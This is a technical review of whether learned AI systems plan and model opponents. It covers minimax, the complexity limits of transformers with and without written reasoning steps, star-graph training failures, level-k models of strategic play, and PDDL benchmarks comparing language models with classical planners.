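# Explicit planning and reasoning about opponents in learned AI systems

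## What planning and reasoning about an opponent mean

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by working out what future actions would lead to. For a long time, programmers wrote the planning in game-playing programs by hand, so anyone with the source code could see whether a program planned and which lines did it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked at least twelve half-moves ahead and used a formula to score the positions it reached.

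Learned systems are harder to interpret because nobody writes the procedure they follow. A neural network starts out as a large set of random numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. This is true of networks trained on a single game, such as chess or Go, and of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. When one of these systems plays well against an opponent, an observer can see that the moves are good but still has to find out what produced them.

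### Three questions

"Strategic reasoning" can mean that a system plans, that it predicts what its opponent will do, or that it understands why its own strategy works. A system can do one of these without another.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful definition of planning. It counts an agent as planning if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The paper studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle with no opponent in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and the definition does not mention an opponent either.

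Predicting an opponent's next action requires an opponent model, which represents how that particular opponent chooses. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent broadly, as a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general style. Such a model can be very crude. Someone who notices that a friend usually opens rock-paper-scissors with rock, and so plays paper, is using an opponent model with hardly any planning. A model can also represent what the other player believes, wants or intends. Psychologists call the ability to infer these mental states theory of mind, and correctly predicting an action does not by itself show that ability.

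Grasping why a strategy works is the vaguest of the three. One workable reading is that the system has identified the reason the strategy succeeds, so it can use the strategy where that reason applies and drop it where it no longer does. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, worries about systems that are right for the wrong reasons. She said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust the system.

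A system can win without planning or reasoning about its opponent. Zhu's lecture slides, *Uncertainty and Utilities*, give a clear example, a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe. The table lists a good move for every position, so a program that follows it never loses. During play, the program does not compute future positions or represent the opponent or lines of three, though whoever compiled the table may have done all of this beforehand. Chess has far too many positions for such a table, so a chess network must have learned something more general, but that could still be a very large collection of rules of thumb about what good positions look like.

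In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, play repeated hide-and-seek. Both players choose one of two actions each round. The seeker scores when the choices match, and the hider scores when they differ. Further training on labelled records of past games raised the model's score in both roles against the kind of opponent it had trained on. The researchers then showed the trained model recorded histories and compared its forecasts with the opponent's true probabilities. Its mean squared error was 0.131, down from 0.168 before training, but a rule that always forecasts fifty-fifty had an error of only 0.052. The test used just six histories of ten rounds, but the gap between the model's improved play and its poor forecasts is a good reason to measure the two separately.

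### A small game tree

Suppose we can make move A or move B, and the opponent then picks one of two replies. After A, the replies are worth 12 or −4 points to us. After B, they are worth 3 or 2. The opponent loses whatever we gain, which makes the game zero-sum.

| How the opponent replies | Value of A | Value of B | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, each reply equally likely | (12 − 4) / 2 = 4 | (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 | A |
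| Always with the reply worst for us | −4 | 2 | B |

The second row is minimax reasoning. We assume that the opponent will minimise our result, find the worst outcome of each move, and take the move whose worst outcome is best:

$$\max_{\text{our moves}} \; \min_{\text{replies}} \; \text{value} = \max(-4,\, 2) = 2.$$

In a longer game, the calculation starts from the final positions and works backwards, taking the maximum value at each of our turns and the minimum at each of the opponent's.

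Most opponents fall between the two rows. If our opponent finds the reply that is worst for us with probability $p$, then A is worth $12 - 16p$ on average and B is worth $3 - p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.6$, so A is better only if $p$ is below that. We can't work out $p$ from the rules of the game, so we need an opponent model to estimate it from how the opponent plays.

Charikar and Sadigh (2019), in *Lecture 9*, notes for a Stanford course, use a very similar game to show general properties of minimax play. It guarantees at least its computed value against every opponent, which is 2 points here. But it can score less than another strategy would when the opponent is known to be weaker. Against the random opponent, a minimax player chooses B and averages 2.5 points instead of the 4 available from A.

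Mistaking a hostile opponent for a random one is the worse error here. Taking A against a hostile opponent loses 6 points compared with B, while taking B against a random one loses only 1.5 compared with A. Zhu shows the same imbalance in a classroom version of Pac-Man, with five games for each pairing of program and ghost. A program designed for random ghosts won one game in five against a ghost that hunted it, with an average score of −303. A minimax program won all five games against either kind of ghost, and its average of 493 against the random ghost was only 10 points lower than that of the program designed for random ghosts. Designers of game programs have often accepted a small loss like this for the sake of caution.

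The minimax program plans explicitly, but its prediction of the opponent is an assumption fixed in advance, which nothing the opponent does in the game will change. Albrecht and Stone describe minimax as the dominant approach in early work on games like chess. They describe opponent modelling as a response to the observation that real players have limits, which a program can exploit to get better results than minimax would. In games with simultaneous moves or hidden cards, equilibrium strategies are the corresponding cautious approach.

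### The vocabulary of learned players

The full tree for a game like chess or Go is too large to write out. A typical chess position has about 35 possible moves, and a Go position can have up to 361. Programs therefore stop the search early and estimate the result from the positions they have reached, which learned networks do very well. A value network estimates the expected result of the game from a given position. A policy network gives a probability for each possible move, so that the program can focus its search on the promising ones. A single network can do both.

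Many of these networks learn through self-play, in which they play games against copies of themselves. This method needs no human games, and the opponent improves along with the learner. But because the system has only played against itself, it may not learn to predict how a different opponent will play, even if it becomes strong.

A best response is the action that does best against a given prediction of the opponent's behaviour. In the small tree, A is the best response to a random opponent and B to a hostile one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that computing a best response requires an estimate of the opponent's policy, which is hard to get when the opponent is also estimating the player's policy. Each player's guess depends on what it thinks the other will guess, with no obvious stopping point.

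Xie and colleagues arrange these pieces in a chain, in which the history of play leads to a forecast, then a best response, then an action, and finally a score. A player can fail at any step. It can forecast well and then choose badly, or skip the forecast and still score well by repeating whatever has worked so far. One therefore can't tell from the score alone how the player reached it.

### Where planning can happen

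Planning is most visible when a search program uses a network. Search means generating several candidate continuations, evaluating them and selecting among them. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model on board-game positions written as text and used it to guide Monte Carlo tree search, a standard program for exploring lines of play. The program keeps the tree, and the network supplies moves and evaluations. A system like this plans because it was built to search, but the network inside it may or may not plan. People who argue about "AlphaGo" or "the chess engine" often don't say whether they mean the whole system or only the network.

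Planning can also happen in text that a language model writes before it answers. Schultz and colleagues trained their model to write out a search tree, line by line, and then name its move, with no outside program. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write intermediate reasoning before answering, do something looser in ordinary words. (The terminology is a trap here. Schultz and colleagues call their written-out version "internal" search, because no external program runs it, but the tree sits in the text for anyone to read.)

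The last place is the network's own activations, the numbers that pass through it while it computes a single output. Reading these requires special tools. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a language model as planning in this way only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a representation of "accountant" should already make the model write "an" rather than "a" before it. The alternative is improvisation, in which the model picks each word as it comes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model, Gemma-2-2B, improvised a rhyme in a task where earlier researchers had found a larger model planning one. Both models rhymed, so the finished couplets would not have shown the difference.

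Look-ahead inside a network means that the network uses information about a possible future move or state to choose its current move. Search is a stronger claim because it requires competing candidates. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report look-ahead along a single line of play but did not test whether the network compares lines. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan in the activations that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead but very little evidence of competing plans with values assigned to them, so a network can apparently hold a plan without an identifiable search.

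### The dispute

One side holds that trained systems match patterns. In this view, they have learned from an enormous number of examples to produce whatever resembles a good continuation, and they cannot consider a strategy in the abstract. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose background is in planning algorithms, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues urge researchers to stop treating the text these models write before answering as a record of thinking. His group had found that replacing correct intermediate text with wrong or irrelevant text did not hurt performance on a formal reasoning task. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) goes further, arguing that standard definitions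 of reasoning do not fit the computations language models perform.

Others argue that training can produce real planning, because planning is a good way to get the results that training rewards. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) describe the pattern-matching argument, then report that the best recent models solve about as many hard planning tasks as the strongest classical planners, which are hand-written search programs. Bush and colleagues offer evidence from inside their Sokoban network. They located plans in its activations, altered them, and watched the agent carry out the altered plan.

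These camps are partly addressing different questions. Kambhampati's evidence is mostly about written text, which can be a poor record of a computation that does involve planning. A high benchmark score doesn't establish planning either, because a system can get good results without it, as the tic-tac-toe table does. Pattern matching doesn't rule out planning, since a network could learn a general procedure for looking ahead and trigger it by recognising patterns. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) leaves open whether it found true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The answer may also differ between parts of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters and found two separate abilities. Working out what an action does improved with model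 size and written reasoning, while working out which states and goals are reachable at all barely changed.

Still, some observations would help distinguish planning from pattern matching. If a system is matching patterns, its performance should collapse when a task keeps its structure but loses its familiar names, or when play reaches positions unlike those in training. Tampering with its supposed plan should also leave its next action unchanged. If the system is planning, its performance should survive the renaming, extra computing time should improve its moves on hard problems, and changing the future it represents should change its present action in the corresponding direction. A system that reasons about its opponent should correctly revise its forecasts when the opponent changes but the rules stay the same. A system that grasps why a strategy works should adapt or abandon it when that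 reason no longer holds.

The evidence comes in several kinds, and they bear on different questions:

- Mathematical theory sets limits on what a network can compute before it answers, and identifies the games in which a player must predict its opponent to do well.
- Planning benchmarks pose puzzles with checkable solutions. They test planning, usually with no opponent present.
- Match results, from single-game systems and from language models at chess, poker and bluffing games, measure playing strength.
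- Prediction experiments score a system's forecasts of its opponent separately from its winnings.
- Attacks on superhuman Go programs look for odd ways of playing that a strong system cannot handle, and so probe what its strength rests on.
- Studies of activations look for represented futures inside game-playing networks and language models, then alter them to see whether behaviour follows.
- Tests of understanding change the rules, or ask for reasons and compare the reasons with the play.

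## Theoretical limits on planning, and when an opponent must be predicted

### How hard planning is in general

The standard formal description of a planning task has a list of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action can be taken only when certain facts hold, and it makes some facts true or false. With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ possible states, so a task that fits on a page can have more states than any computer could list. Plans can also be very long. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and over a million for twenty.

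Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a task of this kind has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that planning is in this class and that every other problem in it can be translated efficiently into a planning task.

A program can check for a plan in limited memory because it never has to store the whole plan. To find out whether a route of at most $2^k$ steps leads from one state to another, it tries every possible halfway state and checks whether routes of at most $2^{k-1}$ steps lead from the first state to the halfway state and from there to the second. These checks nest only about $n$ deep, so the program stores about $n$ states at a time, although it may run for a very long time. Conversely, any computation that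 uses limited memory can be translated into a planning problem, with facts representing the computer's memory and actions representing its instructions. A plan then exists exactly when the computer would output yes, so a fast general planner would solve everything in PSPACE quickly.

Almost nobody expects such a planner to exist, but nobody has proved that it can't. Such a proof would have to show that PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Proving that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, would be enough. *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, still listed P versus NP among the unsolved problems in November 2026.

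The hardness result applies to a program that must handle every possible task, but particular tasks can be far easier. Tower of Hanoi, for example, requires very long plans, though a simple rule gives each move. A system could therefore play one game extremely well without being a good general planner.

Some finer estimates of how long hard problems take assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle with $n$ true-or-false variables, needs at least $2^{cn}$ time for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. Any lower bound that assumed the hypothesis, whether for planning or for neural networks, is therefore no longer supported. The PSPACE result still stands because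 it did not use the hypothesis. The refutation does not make planners faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at once, using the output of the layer below. A model with 50 layers therefore performs 50 rounds of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A longer problem increases the amount of parallel computation in each round but not the number of rounds.

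*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what follows from this. A transformer can only solve problems in the class TC⁰ if it has a constant number of layers, stores numbers with a precision that grows logarithmically with the input length, and answers without writing any intermediate steps. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority vote. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. The resulting circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant. The majority gates handle the averages that transformers compute when they combine information from many positions.

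Following five cups through a list of swaps is probably outside TC⁰. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the one before, so a person would work through the list in order. The task is complete for NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, no transformer meeting the conditions above can follow the cups through lists of every length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls it widely believed that they differ, but this is unproved.

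Graph connectivity, the task of determining whether a route leads from one node of a network to another, is closer to planning. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that transformers of bounded depth can't solve this directly either, again under standard assumptions. The assumptions are needed because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has even shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

For fully general planning, we can drop the assumptions. Every problem in TC⁰ can be solved with logarithmic memory, and the space hierarchy theorem proves that polynomial memory solves strictly more problems. So a transformer of this kind that answers immediately cannot decide whether a plan exists for tasks of every size.

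These theorems limit real systems less than they seem to, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without end, while a chessboard always has 64 squares. We can't use them to determine whether a particular chess network plans. A network can also, in principle, look ahead more moves than it has layers. If one layer works out what is reachable in two steps, the next can join two of those routes to cover four, and $k$ layers can cover $2^k$. Twelve layers would reach 4,096 steps this way, if the network were wide enough to keep track of all the routes. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that determining connectivity needs only a logarithmic number of layers, as this doubling method would.

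### How written steps lift the limit

When a language model writes out intermediate steps, each token becomes part of the input for the next one. This gives the model another full pass through its layers, with a record of its progress. In the cup example, the model can write down the new arrangement after every swap, so each pass requires little computation.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how the gain depends on the number of steps. The last row of the table comes from other work that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

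| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most what logarithmic memory allows, so probably not graph connectivity |
| About $n$ | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups, but nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
| About $n^2$ | Graph connectivity, among other things |
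| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

Both the limits and the constructions assume logarithmic precision, though some proofs of the last row allow more. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other positions. This form spreads its weight equally over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. The constructions also assume that a position cannot attend to itself and that the network can normalise selected parts of its internal state. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, later work proved the unlimited case for softmax attention, which practical models use.

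In the constructions, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves a head along a tape and reads and writes symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and how the head moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past movements to locate the head, finds the last time the head was in the same place, and looks up the symbol written then.

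Writing out intermediate steps greatly expands the range of planning problems a transformer can solve. But a polynomial number of steps only lets it solve problems in P, and general planning is PSPACE-complete. Unless P equals PSPACE, some planning tasks would require a text whose length grows faster than any polynomial. These theorems all concern what some setting of the network's weights could compute, and training may not find that setting.

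### Whether training finds the solution

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a simple example in which training fails to find a solution that the network can represent. The graph is a star with several arms leading out from a central node. The model receives the central node, a goal at the end of one arm and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step involves a choice, and the easy way to make it is to trace the arm back from the goal to the centre.

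The trouble comes from the usual way of training language models, in which the model sees the correct answer up to each position and learns to predict the next token. Once it sees the correct first node on the arm, it can get every later node by looking up the single connection that leads outwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his coach. The model can use the cheat to fit nearly all of the training signal, so it can learn to look ahead only from the first node.

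The first node alone gives the model very little to learn from. To trace an arm of $l$ steps, the model must get $l$ operations right in a row, and one mistake usually ruins the answer. If it has $m$ candidate operations for each step, there are $m^l$ combinations, and a nearly correct one scores no better than a bad one. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from the first node alone takes exponential time.

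Their experiments used transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, with about 50% accuracy for two arms and 20% for five. When given a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end on most graphs, whether or not it led to the goal. Training them to write the path backwards from the goal fixed the problem. Hiding the earlier part of the answer during training also fixed it on some of the easier graphs.

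This objection differs from the familiar one that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it could still have learned a good plan that it sometimes fails to carry out. The star-graph models never learned the plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same failure would occur in richer tasks such as writing stories, where an author may have to settle the backstory before writing the opening conflict.

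Later work has narrowed the argument a lot. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that the original task was unlearnable in his setting, even with nine nodes, but found several small changes that made it learnable with ordinary next-token training. One was to mask or replace some of the answer tokens the model sees during training. Frydenlund traces the failure to the design of the task, which gives the model so much help with the easy steps that the model never practises pieces of the hard one. He also notes that the conjecture about stories was proposed without any experiment. His results refute the general claim, but his fixes worked less well on larger graphs, so he did not find a way to train strong graph searchers.

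Changing the training objective also helps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On a star with two arms, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while predicting one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. The models still wrote one token at a time when tested, so the improvement came entirely from training. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, this objective leads the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to find the node before it, which is the backwards solution. Accuracy on 3-SAT puzzles rose from 10% to 87%, but on an arithmetic game called Countdown it rose only from 60% to 65%. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use the method.

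Reasoning models can also get around the problem by writing the path backwards before committing to a first move. Bachmann and Nagarajan explained that their result doesn't contradict the benefits of written reasoning, because their task doesn't let the model write out any reasoning before the first node. The star graph result therefore doesn't establish a general limit on language models.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used more varied graphs and trained small transformers to name the next node on a route to a goal. Models trained on randomly generated graphs, which rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, failed when the goal was further away. When the researchers balanced the examples across distances and made shortcut strategies useless, a six-layer model became nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. It had learned a version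 of the doubling method, merging sets of reachable nodes layer by layer.

Larger graphs remained difficult, and neither adding parameters nor having the model write out its search steps solved this. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn the task with standard training. Frydenlund also found larger graphs difficult. However, Saparov and colleagues' forecast is hard to extend to planning by large models, because the best language models rivalled classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' 2025 study.

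### When a player needs a model of its opponent

So far there has been no opponent. Matching pennies is about the simplest game that has one. Two players each show a coin, and we win 1 point if the coins match and lose 1 if they differ. If we show heads with probability $p$ and the opponent does so with probability $q$, our average result per round is

$$(2p - 1)(2q - 1).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is zero for every $q$, so a player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, the best response is to show heads every time, which wins 70% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 points a round.

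| How often we show heads | Average against the 70% opponent | Average against the opponent best suited to beat us |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −1 |

The right-hand column is each strategy's exploitability with the sign reversed. To earn anything, we have to accept some risk and have a reason to believe the 70% figure. Ten rounds would be weak evidence, because a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. This is the same game as the hide-and-seek Xie and colleagues used to test forecasts.

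The fair coin is an equilibrium strategy. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has one, and its guarantee holds without any model of the particular opponent. Finding the strategy may take a lot of computation about what any opponent could do, but a player can do this before learning who the opponent is. In richer games such as poker, an equilibrium strategy can also profit when the opponent makes outright mistakes, but a player who wants to gain as much as possible from a particular opponent's habits still has to predict them.

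With three players, the guarantee can fail. Suppose each player shows a coin, and anyone who is the odd one out pays 1 point to each of the others. If all three toss fair coins, everyone averages zero and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the other two always show heads and we keep tossing a fair coin, we are the odd one out in half the rounds and lose an average of 1 point a round. Predicting their behaviour would let us show heads as well and lose nothing.

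Even in a two-player game, players with shared interests may have to predict each other's choices. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road pass safely if they both keep left or both keep right. Both conventions are equilibria, but a driver who follows one will crash into a driver who follows the other.

### A formal line between strategic and non-strategic behaviour

Researchers who study how people actually play games often sort players into levels. A level-0 player uses some rule that involves no response to a predicted opponent. A level-1 player responds to level-0 play, and players at higher levels respond to a mixture of the levels below. These responses are noisy, so that better actions are more likely without being certain:

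$$P(a) \propto e^{\lambda u(a, s)}.$$

Here $u(a, s)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against predicted behaviour $s$, and $\lambda$ controls how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. This rule is called quantal best response.

GameNet, a neural network from 2016 that predicts people's choices in one-shot games, learned its level-0 rule from data. It predicted best when its designers removed all the higher levels. People might not have been reasoning about their opponents, or the supposedly level-0 network might have been modeling that reasoning. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026) proved that the network could do so by giving weights for a three-layer version that finds the action offering the opponent its highest possible payoff and then computes a quantal best response to it.

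Their definition of non-strategic behaviour starts from a minimal standard for predictions of an opponent. If one of the opponent's actions beats all the others by a large enough margin whatever anyone else does, the prediction must make that action the most likely one. A model of behaviour is "weakly non-strategic" if its behaviour is not a quantal best response to any prediction that meets this standard.

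ElementaryNet meets the definition because it combines the two players' payoffs for each possible outcome into a single number before doing anything more complicated. If that number is the sum of the payoffs, an outcome worth 10 to us and 0 to the opponent looks the same as one worth 0 to us and 10 to the opponent. We need the opponent's payoffs to form a belief about it and our own payoffs to respond to that belief, but we can't recover either from the sum. If the number is only our own payoff, we can compare our actions but don't know what the opponent wants.

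A formula could encode both payoffs in one number, for example by alternating their digits. The proof rules this out by requiring that the formula either ignore one payoff completely or lose an unlimited amount of information about both. ElementaryNet's linear formulas always meet this requirement. The network may use several formulas, but each produces its own set of action probabilities, and the network only averages these at the end. In the paper's 2025 version, d'Eon and colleagues cite a lemma that such an average either ignores the opponent's payoffs or keeps some minimum probability on actions that are worse than another whatever the opponent does, however large the loss.

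The experiments used 26,553 human choices from 366 games. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted these choices very badly, worse than a simple model that added strategic levels to random level-0 play. With strategic levels added, it predicted as well as GameNet, to within statistical error. People in these games therefore seem to respond to predictions of what others will do, and GameNet's success without explicit levels was not evidence against that. The fitted models still put over 70% of their weight on level 0, so much of the behaviour looked non-strategic. Restricting the level-0 part to a player's own payoffs made the predictions much worse, so this behaviour wasn't simply selfish.

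These experiments are about predicting people in one-shot games, so they don't show how a network trained to win will behave. The lack of a bottleneck in such a network's architecture doesn't show whether it has learned to reason about its opponent, and a theorem about written steps doesn't show whether a language model uses them to plan. Answering either question requires testing the trained system, starting with whether it can produce plans that work.

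## Planning benchmarks for language models

### Specifying and checking a plan

Researchers usually write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a task into two files. The domain file describes a kind of world by defining its types of object, the facts that can hold there and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects, lists the facts that hold at the start and states the goal.

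The facts an action requires are its preconditions, and the changes it makes are its effects. In the notation of Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, an action $a$ is applicable in a state $s$ if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and taking it leads to the state

$$(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

The action removes the facts in $\mathrm{del}(a)$, adds those in $\mathrm{add}(a)$ and leaves all other facts unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal holds, with each action applicable in the state where it is taken.

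Blocksworld is the most common example. A hand moves blocks one at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, A and B stand on the table, and we want A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | What must hold first | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
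| 2 | Put C down | C is in the hand | All three on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, nothing is on B, the hand is empty | B in the hand, A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is in the hand, nothing is on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | A in the hand, B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A is in the hand, nothing is on B | A on B, B on C |

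If we achieve the two halves of the goal one at a time, we have to undo work whichever half we start with. If we put A on B first, we have to take it off again to move B onto C. If we put B on C straight away, A is at the bottom of the pile, and we have to take B off C again to free it. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, and it is a small example of why a planner has to choose early actions with the later ones in mind.

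A validator is a program that does the bookkeeping in this table. It starts from the initial facts, checks each action's preconditions, updates the facts and finally compares them with the goal. If our plan had started by picking up A, the validator would have rejected it at the first step, because C is on top. Checking a plan is quick even when finding one is very hard. The number of possible arrangements grows from 13 with three blocks to almost 59 million with ten. Nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds sensible, and the validator accepts any valid plan, even if whoever set the task had a different one in mind.

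### The argument that language models can't plan

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released the PlanBench benchmark in 2022, with tasks mostly from Blocksworld and its variants. The tasks were small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps in the Blocksworld set, but the language models of the time did badly on them. GPT-4 solved roughly a third of the Blocksworld tasks. Failed plans often looked plausible but contained an impossible step.

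The researchers then changed the vocabulary of Blocksworld without changing its rules. Picking up a block became "attack", for example. The language models' success rate fell to almost nothing, while a classical planner solves the renamed version as easily as the original because it never uses the meaning of a name.

This collapse is what pattern matching would predict. It became the best-known evidence for the claim that language models can't plan, which Kambhampati and colleagues put in the title of a 2024 position paper. Follow-up experiments also supported the claim. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that prompting models to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only when the prompt was narrowly tailored to the problem. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made them worse, while feedback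 from a sound external checker made them better. Kambhampati's group proposed using language models to suggest plans and such a checker to verify them.

That conclusion was fair for those models, but it applies less clearly to the reasoning models that soon followed. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld tasks. But it solved only about half of the disguised versions and fewer than a quarter of the longer tasks, which needed 20 to 40 steps. It also recognized only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks as unsolvable.

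Names still matter for some models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's predicates, the words for facts such as "on" and "clear", while leaving every optimal plan unchanged. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them changed. The model always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from malformed or inapplicable actions. The partial drop doesn't fit either simple explanation very well, because a system that relied only on names should have fallen to near zero and one that used only the structure should have stayed at 67.5%.

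### Recent models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues used much harder tasks than those in PlanBench. They took eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in total, to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans in that domain exceed 1,000 steps.

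Each model received the PDDL files, a worked example from each of two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL, a standard plan validator, checked the answers, and any valid plan counted, however long. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, ran on the same tasks with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline in such studies, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition.

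| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
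| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

DecStar solved 227 tasks and LAMA 204. Among the older models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress on this test came with GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 and DeepSeek R1 157.

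Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to establish that it plans better than Scorpion Maidu. Each model had only one attempt, and some differences look like chance. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with meaningless names than with the normal ones. The planners might also have solved more with a longer time limit. But within those limits, a language model without tools matched specialised search programs on the kind of problem they are designed for, which contradicts the claim that such models can't produce plans.

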